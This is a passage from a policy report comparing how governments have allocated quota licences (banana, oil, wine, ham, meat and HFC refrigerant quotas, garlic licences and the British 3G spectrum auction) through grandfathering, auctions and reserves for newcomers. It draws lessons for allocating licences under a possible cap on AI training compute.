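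Many licences therefore went to firms that had never imported bananas, and importers had to buy them to get back to their old volumes. Herrmann and colleagues report a price of about 200 ECU a tonne in the late 1990s (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro). At that price, the whole quota would have been worth about 510 million ECU a year. The rent for a single year was probably lower, because buying a licence also increased a firm's claim to future licences. Officials based each claim on the firm's average trade over three years, including bananas imported under purchased licences.

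A training cap would raise the same question of whose record counts. When a developer trains a model on rented chips, both the developer and the cloud provider can claim to have done the training. An investor who paid for the run might claim credit too. A government could split the credit as the EU did, but cloud providers would then receive licences they might not want to use, and developers would have to buy those licences from them.

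The three-year average also influenced which bananas firms bought. Firms that sold ACP bananas earned licences to import cheaper Latin American ones, so importers paid more for ACP bananas than they otherwise would have. The EU intended this as a hidden subsidy. ACP countries still filled only 72 to 80 per cent of their own quota from 1994 to 1997, and Herrmann and colleagues think they would have filled less without the subsidy.

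The ACP quota was also very large. The EU had set it by adding together each country's best year of exports before 1991, going back to 1965 in some cases. Because the best years fell at different times, the total was probably more than these countries had ever shipped in one year. Cape Verde and Madagascar shipped nothing in the mid-1990s, while Cameroon filled its share completely. AI developers would probably also ask to count their best year, and if a government agreed, their combined claims would exceed the most the industry had ever used at one time.

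Importers filled more of the larger quota, between 87 and 97 per cent in the same years. The lowest rate came in 1995, when the EU gave fixed shares to four Latin American countries and let three of them require export certificates. Herrmann and colleagues think the certificates were the main cause, because they took part of the rent from importers, but importers also needed time to adjust to the new rules. In 1996 Nicaragua filled only 16 per cent of its share.

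The United States and several Latin American countries challenged the system at the WTO. In 1997 a panel ruled against the country shares and the classes of importer, and the EU lost its appeal. From 1999 the EU dropped the classes and the credits for ripening and based licences on bananas that a firm had actually imported. It also set new country shares according to trade from 1994 to 1996. A second panel rejected these shares, partly because the old quotas had distorted trade in those years.

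Any government that wants to update a base period faces the same difficulty. Once a cap has limited training for a few years, developers' recent use mostly reflects how many licences they had. Their use in the last years before the cap shows what they would have done without it, but that evidence becomes more outdated each year.

In 2001 the EU settled with the United States and Ecuador and agreed to give up quotas for Latin American bananas. From January 2006 it charged a tariff of 176 euros a tonne instead. Governments argued about the level of the tariff until 2009, but importers of these bananas no longer needed a record of past imports to enter the market.

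### American oil

From 1959 to 1973 the United States limited oil imports to protect domestic producers, citing national security. The government gave most licences, known as tickets, free to refiners in proportion to the crude oil they had recently processed, and small refiners got more per barrel than large ones. Companies that had imported oil under an earlier voluntary scheme could also keep most of their old allocation, though the government gradually reduced this privilege.

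Many inland refiners had no practical way to use foreign oil. The government did not let them sell their tickets but did let them exchange oil, so an inland refiner could give its ticket to a coastal refiner and receive American oil in return. In the late 1960s foreign oil was roughly 1.25 to 1.50 dollars a barrel cheaper on the East Coast, so tickets for a million barrels could bring in more than a million dollars for a company that never handled the foreign oil.

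The exchanges worked much as the independence property predicts. Foreign oil went to the coastal refineries that could use it, and the formula mostly determined who received the rent. The formula also somewhat affected refining. If a refiner earned one ticket worth 1.25 dollars for every ten barrels it processed, each barrel brought a subsidy of 12.5 cents. The better rate for small refiners probably kept some small plants from closing.

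Oil that entered the United States overland did not need an import licence, so companies shipped Mexican oil by tanker to Brownsville, Texas, loaded it onto lorries, drove it into Mexico and brought it straight back.

President Nixon set up a Cabinet task force under Labor Secretary George Shultz to review the programme. In February 1970 the task force estimated that the programme cost consumers about 5 billion dollars a year, and a majority of its members recommended replacing the quota with a tariff, but Nixon kept the quota. The government replaced it with import fees in 1973, when American oil production was falling, the country needed more foreign oil and world prices were rising.

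Most of the cost to consumers came from the quota itself, so auctioning the tickets would have done little to lower that cost. But free tickets gave refiners, like oil producers, a reason to defend the quota.

### Indian factories

For decades before its reforms of 1991, India required licences for most imports. Officials often allocated foreign materials such as steel and chemicals to manufacturers in proportion to installed capacity, the amount a factory could produce at full speed. The economists Jagdish Bhagwati and Padma Desai argued in *India: Planning for Industrialization* (1970) that this gave firms a reason to build more capacity even when their existing machines stood idle for lack of materials. Bhagwati and T. N. Srinivasan made the same argument in a 1975 study of Indian trade policy.

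Suppose ten firms can each process 100 tonnes a year, the country imports only 500, and licences are shared in proportion to capacity. Each firm gets 50 tonnes. If one firm doubles its capacity, it gets about 91 tonnes and the others drop to about 45. If the other nine then double theirs, every firm is back at 50 tonnes, and the country has twice the processing capacity for the same amount of material.

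India had many idle factories in the 1960s, and firms were still building new ones. The licences were probably not the only reason. Severe droughts in 1965 and 1966 hurt demand, and the official exchange rate made foreign machines cheap for firms that could get permission to import them. The economists relied largely on the incentives in the rules and on industry statistics, which cannot show how much capacity firms built just to get licences.

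Krueger's article on rent-seeking estimated the rents on Indian import licences in 1964 at about 10 billion rupees, roughly 5 per cent of national income. The estimate is rough because Krueger had to assume how much importers would have paid for a licence. A manufacturer could not legally buy licences from a less efficient rival, so building more capacity was one of the few ways to get more.

### Inflating the record

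In each of the last three cases, the formula encouraged firms to do more of whatever it counted. Banana importers paid extra for ACP bananas, Indian manufacturers had a reason to build unneeded factories, and American refiners earned tickets by processing more oil. Sugar exporters could not do this, because the base years were over before the quota began, but those years were also the poorest guide to how well countries could produce sugar later. A government that uses past records has to choose between a fixed base that goes out of date and a moving one that firms can inflate. It can also stop using past records, as the EU did for Latin American bananas and Switzerland did when it began to auction its wine quotas.

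A developer could make a large profit from a training run it didn't need. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours in the earlier example, which would cost about 140 million dollars at 2 dollars an hour. Suppose a government based its first licences on recent training, so that such a run earned half a licence, and a full licence was worth 400 million dollars. The developer would then make a profit of about 60 million dollars, even if the model was useless.

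A banana importer at least had to find buyers for the fruit, whereas a training run could count towards a developer's licence allocation even if nobody bought or used the model. An inspector could confirm from the logs that the computation had taken place, but would find it hard to prove that the developer had never wanted the model, because developers often have good reasons to abandon one.

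## What happened where import licences were auctioned?

An auction needs no base period, because any eligible firm can bid for a licence whatever it imported in the past. Firms therefore have no reason to inflate their import records, and officials don't have to update them. Few governments have auctioned import licences. New Zealand and Australia held auctions in the 1980s, and Switzerland began to auction licences for wine and ham in 1997 and later added other meat.

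### Swiss white wine

Swiss white wine is the closest thing to a before-and-after test, because the government allocated import licences for it by four methods between mid-1995 and 1997.

Until June 1995, established importers held the Swiss wine import quota according to their past shares. *The Impact of Tariff-Rate Quotas and Imperfect Competition on Market Access* (Joerin, 2001) describes firms that imported wine in barrels and bottled it for the Swiss market. Wine cost much more in Switzerland than abroad, so the licences were valuable, and the holders came to see them as a historical right. Newcomers kept asking for a share, and officials tried several times to loosen the system but failed.

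In July 1995 the government switched to licence on demand. About 800 firms together asked for 50 times the available quantity, so cutting every request by the same proportion would have left a firm that asked for 1,000 hectolitres (100,000 litres) with 20 hectolitres.

First come, first served replaced this on 1 January 1996. A few big firms had lorries and railway wagons ready, and by the end of the first week they had used up the whole quota of 150,000 hectolitres, about a fifth of Swiss consumption. To fill it that fast, they had to buy cheap wine in bulk. Little of the better wine or overseas wine got in under the quota, although one importer happened to find a ship from Argentina already loaded with white wine. Everyone else had to pay the higher tariff for the rest of the year. To calm them, the government cut that tariff on bottled wine from 5.70 francs a litre to 3.

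The auctions began in 1997. Anyone resident in Switzerland could send in a sealed bid, and no bidder could win more than 10 per cent of the quota. Joerin and Lengwiler (2004), in *Learning from Financial Markets*, give the results of two of the auctions:

| Year | Quota (hectolitres) | Average bid (francs per hectolitre) | Lowest accepted bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 160,000 | 89 | 51 |
| 2000 | 190,000 | 33 | 18 |

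The auction did not cause the fall from 89 francs to 33. Bidders pay for the gap between Swiss and foreign prices, and the government narrowed that gap by letting in more wine. But the extra 30,000 hectolitres was only about 4 per cent of Swiss consumption, so the larger quota may not explain the whole fall. The Swiss were also drinking less wine, but of better quality, and some firms may have bid too much in the first auction. Two auctions are too few to separate these causes.

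The auction changed who could get a licence and who received the quota rent. In 1998 about 500 firms imported white wine under the quota, and the four largest had only 17 per cent of it. If winners paid what they bid, the treasury received about 14 million francs in 1997 and 6 million in 2000, money that had previously gone to the established importers. Joerin and Lengwiler argue that the auction did not raise the price consumers paid for wine. They do not test this against shop prices, but the earlier sugar example gives the same result.

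In 2001 the government merged the white-wine quota into a single quota of 1.7 million hectolitres for all wine. Importers did not use all of it, so licences no longer carried a rent. Officials went back to first come, first served, the method that had failed in 1996, and expected no rush this time because there was enough quota for everyone.

### Who won the ham licences?

The Parma ham auctions provide better evidence on newcomers. The government auctioned 30 per cent of the quota in 1997, 40 per cent in 1998 and all of it in 1999. In the first two years, it allocated the rest by past market share. In 1999 each bidder could offer up to three combinations of price and quantity, and nobody could win more than 15 per cent of the quota. All winners paid the same price, 632 francs per 100 kilograms.

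The firms that already held quota bid high. Retailers that wanted to import ham themselves had the same right to bid, but they bid less than 632 francs and won nothing. Joerin and Lengwiler attribute this to the existing importers' skill in buying ham in Italy. A retailer without that skill would earn less from the same licence, so it could not bid as much.

Joerin and Lengwiler think the losing bids still mattered. Retailers stood ready to take the licences if the importers offered too little, so the importers could not get them cheaply. This is plausible, but it rests on one auction, and nobody knows what the importers would have bid without the retailers.

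Over several years, the auctions let new firms in but left fewer firms importing overall. Joerin counted 82 firms importing Parma ham in 1997 and 42 in 2000, while the average firm's imports roughly doubled, from 6,400 kilograms to about 12,600. Of the 42 firms, 17 were newcomers, although some of these came from mergers between older importers. At most 25 of the original 82 were therefore still importing in their own names. Many of the small firms had survived only because the old system gave them licences.

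Much like the retailers, a new AI developer could bid for a training licence, but it would usually win only if it expected to earn more from the licence than a developer that already had the staff, data and customers.

### New Zealand's ten years of auctions

New Zealand auctioned import licences from 1981 to 1991 for more than 400 categories of goods, including underwater spear guns and meat offal. Most licence units let the holder import goods worth 2,000 New Zealand dollars. Officials took sealed bids and accepted the highest ones until the quota ran out, and each winner paid the amount it had bid.

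Under the first rules, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Trade and Industry Notices* of January 1981, only firms that had traded actively for the past 12 months could bid. A firm could generally bid for no more than 20 per cent of the licences in a category. The New Zealand Gazette's *Transport Licensing and Import Licence Tendering* (1984) shows that by November 1984 any person or firm domiciled in the country could bid. One bidder entered a bid in a dog's name and brought the dog along when the bid won.

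Firms gained little later advantage from winning a licence. According to the New Zealand Gazette's *ANZCERT Trade Agreement Guidelines*, licences won at auction for Australian goods did not count towards a firm's history in the general licensing system. In some rounds a winner could buy a licence for half its original quantity for the next year at the same price per unit, but only once and only if it had used at least 75 per cent of the first licence.

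New Zealand's government wanted to learn from the auctions how much protection its quotas gave, so that it could replace them with tariffs. It never used the bids to set tariffs, but it usually began by freeing the goods that attracted low bids. Under the rules of 1985, licences for a product became available on demand if winning bids over recent rounds averaged 7.5 per cent or less of the value of the goods. By 1992 the government had abolished all import licensing.

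### Why resale prices were higher

Winners could resell their licences, so economists can compare auction prices with resale prices. *Tariffying auctions* (McAfee, Takacs and Vincent, 1999) uses auction results from 1987 to 1990 and 1,447 resales recorded by an Auckland broker that dealt mainly in clothing. For the categories with resales, winning bids averaged 26 per cent of the value of the goods, excluding the lowest winning bid in each auction. Resale prices averaged 33 per cent, after an adjustment for interest. On a typical unit, that is 520 dollars at auction and 660 on resale.

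The gap is surprising because anyone who later paid 660 dollars could have bid 530 in the auction. McAfee and colleagues tested several explanations.

Bidders may have been cautious, but caution alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 per cent. The firm that wins an auction is often the one that most overestimated the value of the prize, so sensible bidders lower their offers. In a simple model, this produces a gap that large only with three bidders or fewer, and the New Zealand auctions with resales averaged between 44 and 110 bidders, depending on the year.

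Firms that wanted many units may also have bid less for some of them to lower their total cost. In 27 per cent of cases, the bidder with the lowest winning bid had also made a higher one, so some firms paid different prices for identical licences. But the gap was not consistently larger in auctions where firms each made more bids or asked for more varied quantities.

A third possibility is that firms knew too little when they bid, and traded once they learned what the licences were worth. The gap should then be widest where firms resold most, but McAfee and colleagues found the opposite. They tentatively concluded that brokers had bought licences to speculate and then charged high prices in a resale market with little competition. Brokers selling few licences at high prices would fit the finding, but this does not explain why their customers did not bid for themselves.

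The evidence comes from only one broker, and in one clothing category, women's and girls' windjackets, resale prices were instead well below the winning bids. If the resale prices were right, New Zealand's treasury received about four fifths of what the licences were worth.

Switzerland also auctioned licences to import dried ham. By 2010 importers were bringing in about as much ham outside the European quota as inside it. They paid a tariff of 9.35 francs a kilogram on ham outside the quota and none on ham inside it, so a licence saved its holder 9.35 francs a kilogram. Joerin (2014), in *Improving Market Access*, reports that accepted bids averaged 7.83 francs from 2007 to 2009 and 8.34 from 2010 to 2012, or about 84 and 89 per cent of the saving. Part of the gap was probably due to risk, because firms had to bid before they knew how much ham they would sell. In both countries, the auctions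 seem to have collected most, but not all, of the rent.

### Deposits

Some bidders in New Zealand's first round thought they had to include the face value of the licence in their bids, and officials let them withdraw, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Import Licence Tender Results*. The next-highest bidders got the licences. Deliberate defaults were a bigger problem. The original rules gave winners up to six months to pay, so a firm could win a licence, wait, and default if prices fell.

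In November 1985 the New Zealand Gazette's *Import Licence Tendering* required winners to pay 10 per cent within 14 days and the rest within three months. The government barred firms that did not pay from bidding for two years. McAfee and colleagues report that security deposits were introduced in 1986 and ended the defaults. By early 1990, the Gazette's *Call for Tenders* required firms to submit each bid with a bank cheque for 25 per cent of its value.

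Australia also auctioned quota licences in the 1980s, and planned to use the bids to calculate equivalent tariffs. *Essays in International Trade* reports that only registered firms could bid, and that winners paid a deposit when they accepted their licences and got it back when they used them. The deposit discouraged firms from hoarding licences to keep competitors out.

Imai, Krishna and Mukhopadhyay (2004), in *Do security deposit rates matter*, used a broker's records to argue that the deposits may have made the resale market less efficient. A refundable deposit can cause waste if, for example, a firm would lose 4 on a tonne of imports but get back a deposit of 10 by bringing it in. The firm imports the tonne, although nobody wants it at a price that covers the cost.

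An AI developer that could recover a large deposit only by using its training licence might likewise carry out a run it no longer needed. Refunding deposits on licences returned early would avoid this. A deposit also favours companies with cash. A 25 per cent deposit on a bid of 400 million dollars is 100 million, which a young developer would have to raise before it knew whether it had won.

### One price or many

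Every winner in the 1999 ham auction paid the same price, while New Zealand charged each winner its own bid, as Switzerland later did for meat. Suppose a government auctions licences to import 1,000 tonnes of sugar. Firm A bids 48 a tonne for 400 tonnes, B bids 40 for 400, C bids 30 for 200 and D bids 25 for 300. A, B and C win. In a uniform-price auction, all three pay 30 a tonne, the lowest accepted bid, and the treasury gets 30,000. If each pays its own bid, the treasury gets 41,200.

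That comparison wrongly assumes that firms would bid the same under both rules. If A had to pay its own bid, it would offer only a little more than it thought it needed to win. Joerin and Lengwiler report that studies of government bond auctions have reached different conclusions about which format raises more money. In laboratory experiments with students and professional bond traders, uniform pricing raised more.

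Uniform pricing can raise little revenue when there are few bidders. Suppose two firms want the 1,000 licences, each licence is worth 50 to either firm, and bids must be whole numbers. Each firm bids 50 for 499 licences and 1 for another 500. The bids at 50 take 998 licences and the last two go to bids of 1, so both firms pay 1 for everything they win. The treasury gets 1,000 instead of almost 50,000. If one firm raised its lower bid to 2, it would win one more licence but pay twice as much for all the others, so neither firm has a reason to change its bids, and the two might reach this outcome without discussing it.

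This trick fails if each firm pays its own bids, because the 499 licences then cost 50 each. It also fails if the seller can decide how many licences to sell after seeing the bids, because the seller would then sell 998 licences at 50 each and the firms would make no profit.

The Swiss Treasury sells its bonds with this kind of adjustable supply. The two largest banks usually buy between two thirds and three quarters of an issue, yet researchers have found no sign that bidders made excessive profits. About 400 institutions may bid, which probably helps. But Finland admitted only five to ten dealers to its adjustable-supply auctions, and researchers found no collusion there. Joerin and Lengwiler proposed the method for Swiss meat. The regulations now allow it where there are few bidders, but as of 2014 officials had never needed it.

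Adjustable supply might suit a training cap better than a farm quota. An agriculture ministry has promised other countries a minimum quantity of imports, so it cannot hold back licences for long. A government that sold fewer training licences than its cap allowed would break no such promise, but developers would find it harder to plan because they would not know how many it would sell.

### Limits on each bidder

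None of these formats stops a company from buying licences to shut out a rival. In 1991 the American bank Salomon Brothers gained control of 94 per cent of an issue of US Treasury notes, then charged high prices to traders who had promised to deliver them. The limits on each buyer's share, which were 10 per cent for Swiss wine, 15 per cent for ham and 20 per cent in New Zealand's early auctions, made that kind of purchase much harder.

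A limit works only if there are enough bidders. Under a 15 per cent limit, at least seven firms have to win before the whole quota is sold, which was easy with 82 ham importers. Suppose a government offers licences for five frontier training runs, allows each developer one, and finds only five developers able to use them. Each knows it will win with a bid close to zero, so the result is nearly the same as giving the licences away. A sixth serious bidder would force the others to offer at least what a run was worth to that bidder. Britain reserved one licence for a newcomer in its 2000 mobile-phone auction, partly to attract such bidders.

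Resale can undo a limit unless the limit also applies to licences that a firm buys later. Training licences would also be difficult to resell because they would have far fewer traders than clothing licences did. Imai, Krishna and colleagues (2004) explain in *Quota Brokers* that import-licence markets with few buyers and sellers rely on brokers to bring them together.

### Why so few governments auction

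Import-quota auctions are rare mainly because they take the rent away from existing licence holders. Skully argues that, in practice, trade officials care far more about who gets the rent than about efficiency. Swiss meat imports illustrate these politics in detail.

In the early 2000s Switzerland auctioned licences for ham and similar products but allocated about 80 per cent of meat imports according to how much Swiss meat or cattle each firm had bought. An industry body, Proviande, recommended how much to import, and the ministry usually agreed. Only two of Proviande's 14 members represented consumers. In 2005 parliament decided to auction the other meat quotas too. Joerin gives figures for 2012–13, including these:

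| Product | Quota auctioned (tonnes) | Bidding firms | Average bid (francs per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry | 47,600 | 73 | 2.04 |
| High-quality beef | 4,646 | 61 | 11.82 |
| Dried ham from the EU | 1,100 | 77 | 8.74 |
| Veal | 304 | 26 | 6.89 |
| Pork carcasses | 1,950 | 22 | 0.80 |
| Horsemeat | 5,040 | 14 | 0.25 |

Opponents had warned that a few firms would buy everything, but this did not happen. The auctions brought the state about 200 million francs in 2012, most of it from poultry and high-quality beef. Firms that slaughtered and processed meat had done better under the old system, and the butchers' and meat processors' association wanted it back. It pressed members of parliament so hard that, from 2015, half of the beef, veal and lamb quotas again went to firms according to their domestic purchases.

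The *Federal Act of 29 April 1998 on Agriculture* now allocates 40 per cent of the shares for cattle, sheep, goat and horse meat according to the number of animals each firm slaughters. A further 10 per cent of most beef and sheep shares goes to firms that buy animals at public markets. A firm can therefore get more licences by slaughtering more animals, much as Indian manufacturers could get them by building factories.

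The change had little visible effect on trade. In the three years after 2015, importers still filled the quota for high-quality beef, and the big importers' share of it barely changed. Switzerland made the opposite change in 2018, when it began to auction part of its table-potato quota, and again little changed. Other things also changed in those years, but the dispute over beef seems to have been mostly about who received the rent.

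According to FOAG (2025), the federal agriculture office, Switzerland still allocates import licences by auction, first-come, first-served allocation, market share or domestic purchases, depending on the product.

Some officials have avoided auctions because they feared that one group would buy all the licences and push prices up by leaving some unused. Others had to consider foreign exporters who already received the rent under trade agreements and might retaliate if they lost it. Auctions also tend to disappear where they work well. New Zealand freed imports of goods that attracted low bids, and Switzerland dissolved its white-wine quota once bids fell. A count of current auctions therefore misses some of the successful ones.

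A government that auctioned training licences from the first day of a cap would have an advantage over the Swiss, because no developer would yet hold free licences to defend. Established developers would still object, since they now train without paying for permission. They might also prefer free licences because the auction price would show the public how much a free licence was worth.

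## Can reserved shares and fees open a historical system to newcomers?

Under grandfathering, a firm that imported nothing in the base period gets no licences. Governments that want to keep the method but let new firms in have mainly tried reserving part of the quota for newcomers, or charging a fee so that established firms no longer get the whole quota rent for free.

### American refrigerants

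Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the cooling gases in many fridges and air conditioners, are powerful greenhouse gases. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of December 2020 requires the United States to cut its production and consumption of them by 85 per cent by 2036. Each year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a limited number of allowances, which firms need to make or import the gases. One allowance covers an amount with roughly the warming effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide, so a tonne of R-410A, a common air-conditioning refrigerant, takes about 2,088 allowances.

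EPA gives the allowances away in proportion to each firm's past activity, measured as the average of its three best years between 2011 and 2019. EPA uses the best years only to divide a total that Congress had fixed, whereas the EU added up best years to set one of its banana quotas.

According to EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, the agency issued 273.5 million consumption allowances for 2022, which limit production and imports together. Honeywell received 30 per cent of them, and the five largest holders 72 per cent.

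EPA worried that newcomers would have to buy allowances that their competitors had received for free. *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021), the EPA rule that set up the system, therefore reserved 7.5 million allowances, less than 3 per cent of the total. Makers of certain products, such as inhalers, had first claim on the reserve, followed by importers that the agency had overlooked. New importers could share what was left, up to 200,000 allowances each, enough for about 96 tonnes of R-410A.

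Some firms warned EPA that newcomers had multiplied in Europe and were hard to monitor. EPA responded by asking each applicant for an import plan and the name of a foreign supplier. The regulation, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§84.15 Set-aside of application-specific allowances, production allowances, and consumption allowances* (2024), also required applicants to list all their owners. It excluded any firm that shared an owner with an existing allowance holder, had family ties to one, or had been affiliated with one in the past five years. Newcomers could not transfer their allowances.

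Forty-five firms applied as newcomers. EPA's notice of April 2022 reports that it rejected seven because their applications were incomplete, they were not new to importing or they had links to an existing holder. The other 38 received a total of 6.7 million allowances, and 27 of them got the maximum. Honeywell received 12 times as much as all the newcomers together. EPA had dropped its plan to admit only small businesses, so the winners included Advance Auto Parts, a national chain of car-parts shops. EPA gave the remaining 480,000 or so allowances to the established holders.

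When EPA (2023) set the rules for 2024 to 2028, it kept these newcomers as permanent holders but created no new reserve. A firm that had received 200,000 allowances got about 129,000 in 2024, when the national cap fell by a third. EPA's *HFC Allowances* shows that the same group received allowances again for 2027. A firm entering the business today has to buy allowances from a holder or wait for the new rules due in 2029.

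### What the newcomers did with their allowances

The ban on transfers ended in 2024. EPA's draft report *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026) lists 12 of the 38 newcomers among the firms that transferred 99 or 100 per cent of their allowances in 2025. Eight had done so in 2024.

EPA knows that some holders no longer import or distribute HFCs and sell their allowances purely for the money. But it also points out that cylinders of R-410A sold for a third of the expected price in 2024, so some importers may have earned more by selling their allowances than by using them. The report lists sellers and buyers separately, so it doesn't show who bought the newcomers' allowances. The three biggest buyers in 2025 were the producers Mexichem and Chemours and an established importer, First Continental International, which bought six times its own allocation.

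Some newcomers did build a business. Cross World Group bought 170,000 extra allowances in 2025 and imported more than twice its original allocation. Summit Refrigerants also bought more allowances than it had been allocated.

Resale did no obvious harm to the supply of refrigerants, since buyers presumably wanted the allowances more than the sellers did. But for about a third of the newcomers, the reserve had become a source of free yearly income. EPA could have taken back the allowances of firms that stopped importing and offered them to new applicants, but it let those firms keep receiving free allowances and selling them.

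Some newcomers also broke the rules. American Air Components imported about twice its allocation in 2022, and EPA's *Administrative Consequences Under the HFC Allocation Rule* shows that it has since lost about 435,000 allowances, more than two years' worth at its original rate. But the largest penalties went to established firms. Honeywell lost 4.6 million allowances, spread over five years, for producing and importing more than its allowances covered. Altair Partners lost 2.4 million of its 2.9 million allowances for 2022 because it had misreported the data EPA used to set its share. A regulator that carefully checks newcomers but trusts established firms' historical claims could therefore miss larger violations.

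### The court challenge to past market share

EPA did not count imports after 2019 when it allocated allowances because it suspected that firms had stockpiled HFCs once they expected a cap. Imports in 2021 were 215 per cent of the 2020 level, and five companies accounted for 97 per cent of the net increase. EPA thought some of them were betting that it would base allowances on recent imports.

IGas, one of the largest importers, argued that EPA should have counted 2020, because the market for servicing existing equipment had grown. Another importer, Choice Refrigerants, argued that the law itself was unconstitutional because Congress had given EPA no guidance on who should receive allowances, and so had handed over its power to make law. NCLA, which represents Choice, complains on its page *RMS of Georgia, LLC d/b/a Choice Refrigerants v. Environmental Protection Agency* that EPA gave allowances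 to Choice's former business partner and to a company that had infringed Choice's patent, and also objects to the reserve for newcomers.

A federal appeals court rejected both challenges in August 2025. Judge Florence Pan (2025), in *IGas Holdings, Inc., et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, explained that Congress had given EPA enough direction by modelling the AIM Act on earlier programmes for refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, which had allocated allowances by market share. The court also accepted that the pandemic made 2020 an unusual year and that including it would disrupt the market. It did not need to decide whether firms had stockpiled. The Supreme Court then declined Choice's request to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power*.

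The ruling helps a government that wants to use grandfathering, but it would protect an American training cap less well, because no earlier AI programme exists that could show what Congress intended. If Congress told an agency to cap training and allocate the licences without specifying how, a disappointed developer could repeat Choice's argument with a better chance of success. Congress could avoid this by naming the allocation method in the law.

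An agency could still change the shares later. EPA (2025) repeats in its notice for 2026 that an allowance "does not constitute a property right".

### Europe's crowd of newcomers

The EU capped HFCs seven years before the United States did, as part of its rules on fluorinated gases, or F-gases. Under a 2014 regulation, each established firm had a reference value, initially its average sales from 2009 to 2012. These firms together received up to 89 per cent of the quota, and the other 11 per cent went mainly to newcomers, in proportion to what they asked for. Every three years the European Commission recalculated the reference values from recent sales, so a newcomer that had sold HFCs also got a reference value.

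This was much more generous than the American reserve, because it reopened. If newcomers took the whole 11 per cent in each three-year period and used it fully, the original firms' share would be

0.89ⁿ

in the nth period. That is 89 per cent in the first period, 79 per cent in the second and 70 per cent in the third.

Companies could apply for free, and the number holding quotas rose from a few hundred to well over a thousand within about five years. If the reserve for a year were 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a hundred newcomers would each get 90,000 tonnes, enough for 43 tonnes of R-410A. Fifteen hundred newcomers would each get 6,000 tonnes, enough for less than 3 tonnes of R-410A. A genuine importer could hardly run a business on that, but someone with ten companies could combine their shares.

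In 2019 the Commission began to treat companies with the same ultimate owner as a single applicant. The present law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/573* (2024), also requires newcomers to have three years' experience of trading in chemicals or servicing equipment such as air conditioners. This kind of test is useful because a firm can pass it without having imported HFCs before.

The cap is also falling, to 94.8 per cent below its 2015 baseline by 2030, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *A Concise Guide to the EU F-Gas Regulation* (2026). A fixed percentage for newcomers therefore amounts to less gas each time the cap falls.

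### Garlic and front companies

European garlic importers found a way around a ban on selling licences. The EU lets in a set quantity of garlic at a duty of 9.6 per cent and charges a further 1,200 euros a tonne on anything beyond it. A licence for 100 tonnes can therefore save an importer up to 120,000 euros. For years the EU gave 70 per cent of the licences to traditional importers and 30 per cent to new ones. Both groups wanted more than they could get, as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 55/2014* (2014) shows for January 2014.

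Established traders had a financial reason to set up new companies. Suppose 300 tonnes are reserved for newcomers and ten genuine ones apply, so each gets 30. If a trader adds five front companies, each of the 15 applicants gets 20. The trader then collects 100 tonnes of licences, worth up to 120,000 euros, for the cost of registering five companies.

A trader could also use a newcomer it did not own. Suppose garlic costs 1,000 euros a tonne before duty. A traditional importer that has used up its licences would pay 2,296 euros to bring in another tonne. Instead, it arranges for a newcomer with a licence to buy the garlic outside the EU, import it for 1,096 euros in total, and resell it to the traditional importer for 1,500. The newcomer earns 404 euros and the traditional importer saves 796, without any transfer of the licence.

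In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice considered an arrangement of this kind, in which the garlic passed through several companies. According to TaxLive's *Cervati and Malvi*, the Court ruled that the rules did not, in principle, forbid it. The deal would be an abuse if the parties had arranged it artificially, mainly to get the lower duty, and national courts had to decide that from the facts. A newcomer would probably be safe if it took a real commercial risk and earned a normal profit, but not if it lent its name for a commission.

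Banana importers had used similar arrangements. Sharpston (2015), in *Ministero dell'Economia e delle Finanze and Others v Francesco Cimmino and Others*, advised the same court on newcomers that imported bananas for traditional operators. The court held that a newcomer had to trade independently and on its own account for as long as it used the licences, not just when it registered.

These tests are reasonable but slow. The judges ruled more than ten years after some of the imports. Since 2021 the EU has tried to prevent the problem by requiring applicants for garlic and some other quotas to register in a central database and declare that they are independent of other applicants.

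### Britain's reserved mobile licence

In 2000 the British government auctioned five licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks. Four companies already ran mobile networks in Britain, so the government reserved one of the licences, licence A, for newcomers. No bidder could win more than one licence. Nine newcomers and the four existing operators took part in the auction, which lasted 150 rounds and raised about 22.5 billion pounds.

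| Licence | Main radio spectrum | Winner | Price (billion pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reserved) | 2 × 15 MHz | TIW | 4.38 |
| B | 2 × 15 MHz | Vodafone | 5.96 |
| C | 2 × 10 MHz | BT | 4.03 |
| D | 2 × 10 MHz | One2One | 4.00 |
| E | 2 × 10 MHz | Orange | 4.10 |

Four companies limited to one licence each could not buy all five, so a newcomer would have won one even without the reserve. The reserve ensured that it was one of the two large licences. TIW, a Canadian company, got the same amount of main spectrum as Vodafone plus a small extra block, and paid 1.58 billion pounds less. The reserve therefore gave TIW a discount of about a quarter, but the price was still very high because other newcomers bid against TIW.

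The Dutch government held a similar auction of five licences a few months later, when five companies already ran networks. It reserved none for newcomers, and only one newcomer stayed to bid. The auction raised about a quarter as much per inhabitant as the British one.

TIW was only partly an outsider, because its backer was Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong conglomerate that had founded Orange and sold its stake the year before. Hutchison soon took over the licence and launched Britain's first 3G network in March 2003 under the name 3, later Three. The network lost money for years but survived as an independent competitor. In 2016 the European Commission blocked its purchase of O2, formerly BT's mobile business, to protect competition. In May 2025 Three merged with Vodafone's British business.

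The reserve therefore gave Britain an additional network for 22 years. It probably worked because the licence was large enough to run a national network and obliged its holder to cover 80 per cent of the population by the end of 2007, and because a firm that had paid 4.38 billion pounds had little reason to leave it unused.

### How to design a reserve

A reserve for new AI developers would have to be large enough for at least one frontier run. If the cap allowed five runs a year, that would mean reserving at least 20 per cent, unless the regulator let newcomers save a smaller share for the next year. If several newcomers qualified, the regulator would have to choose one by auction or by lot, as American officials do with dairy licences, because dividing the run between them would repeat the European mistake.

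Small shares can go unused even when goods are easy to divide. EPA reports that some foreign HFC suppliers insist on minimum orders, so importers are left with allowances they cannot use.

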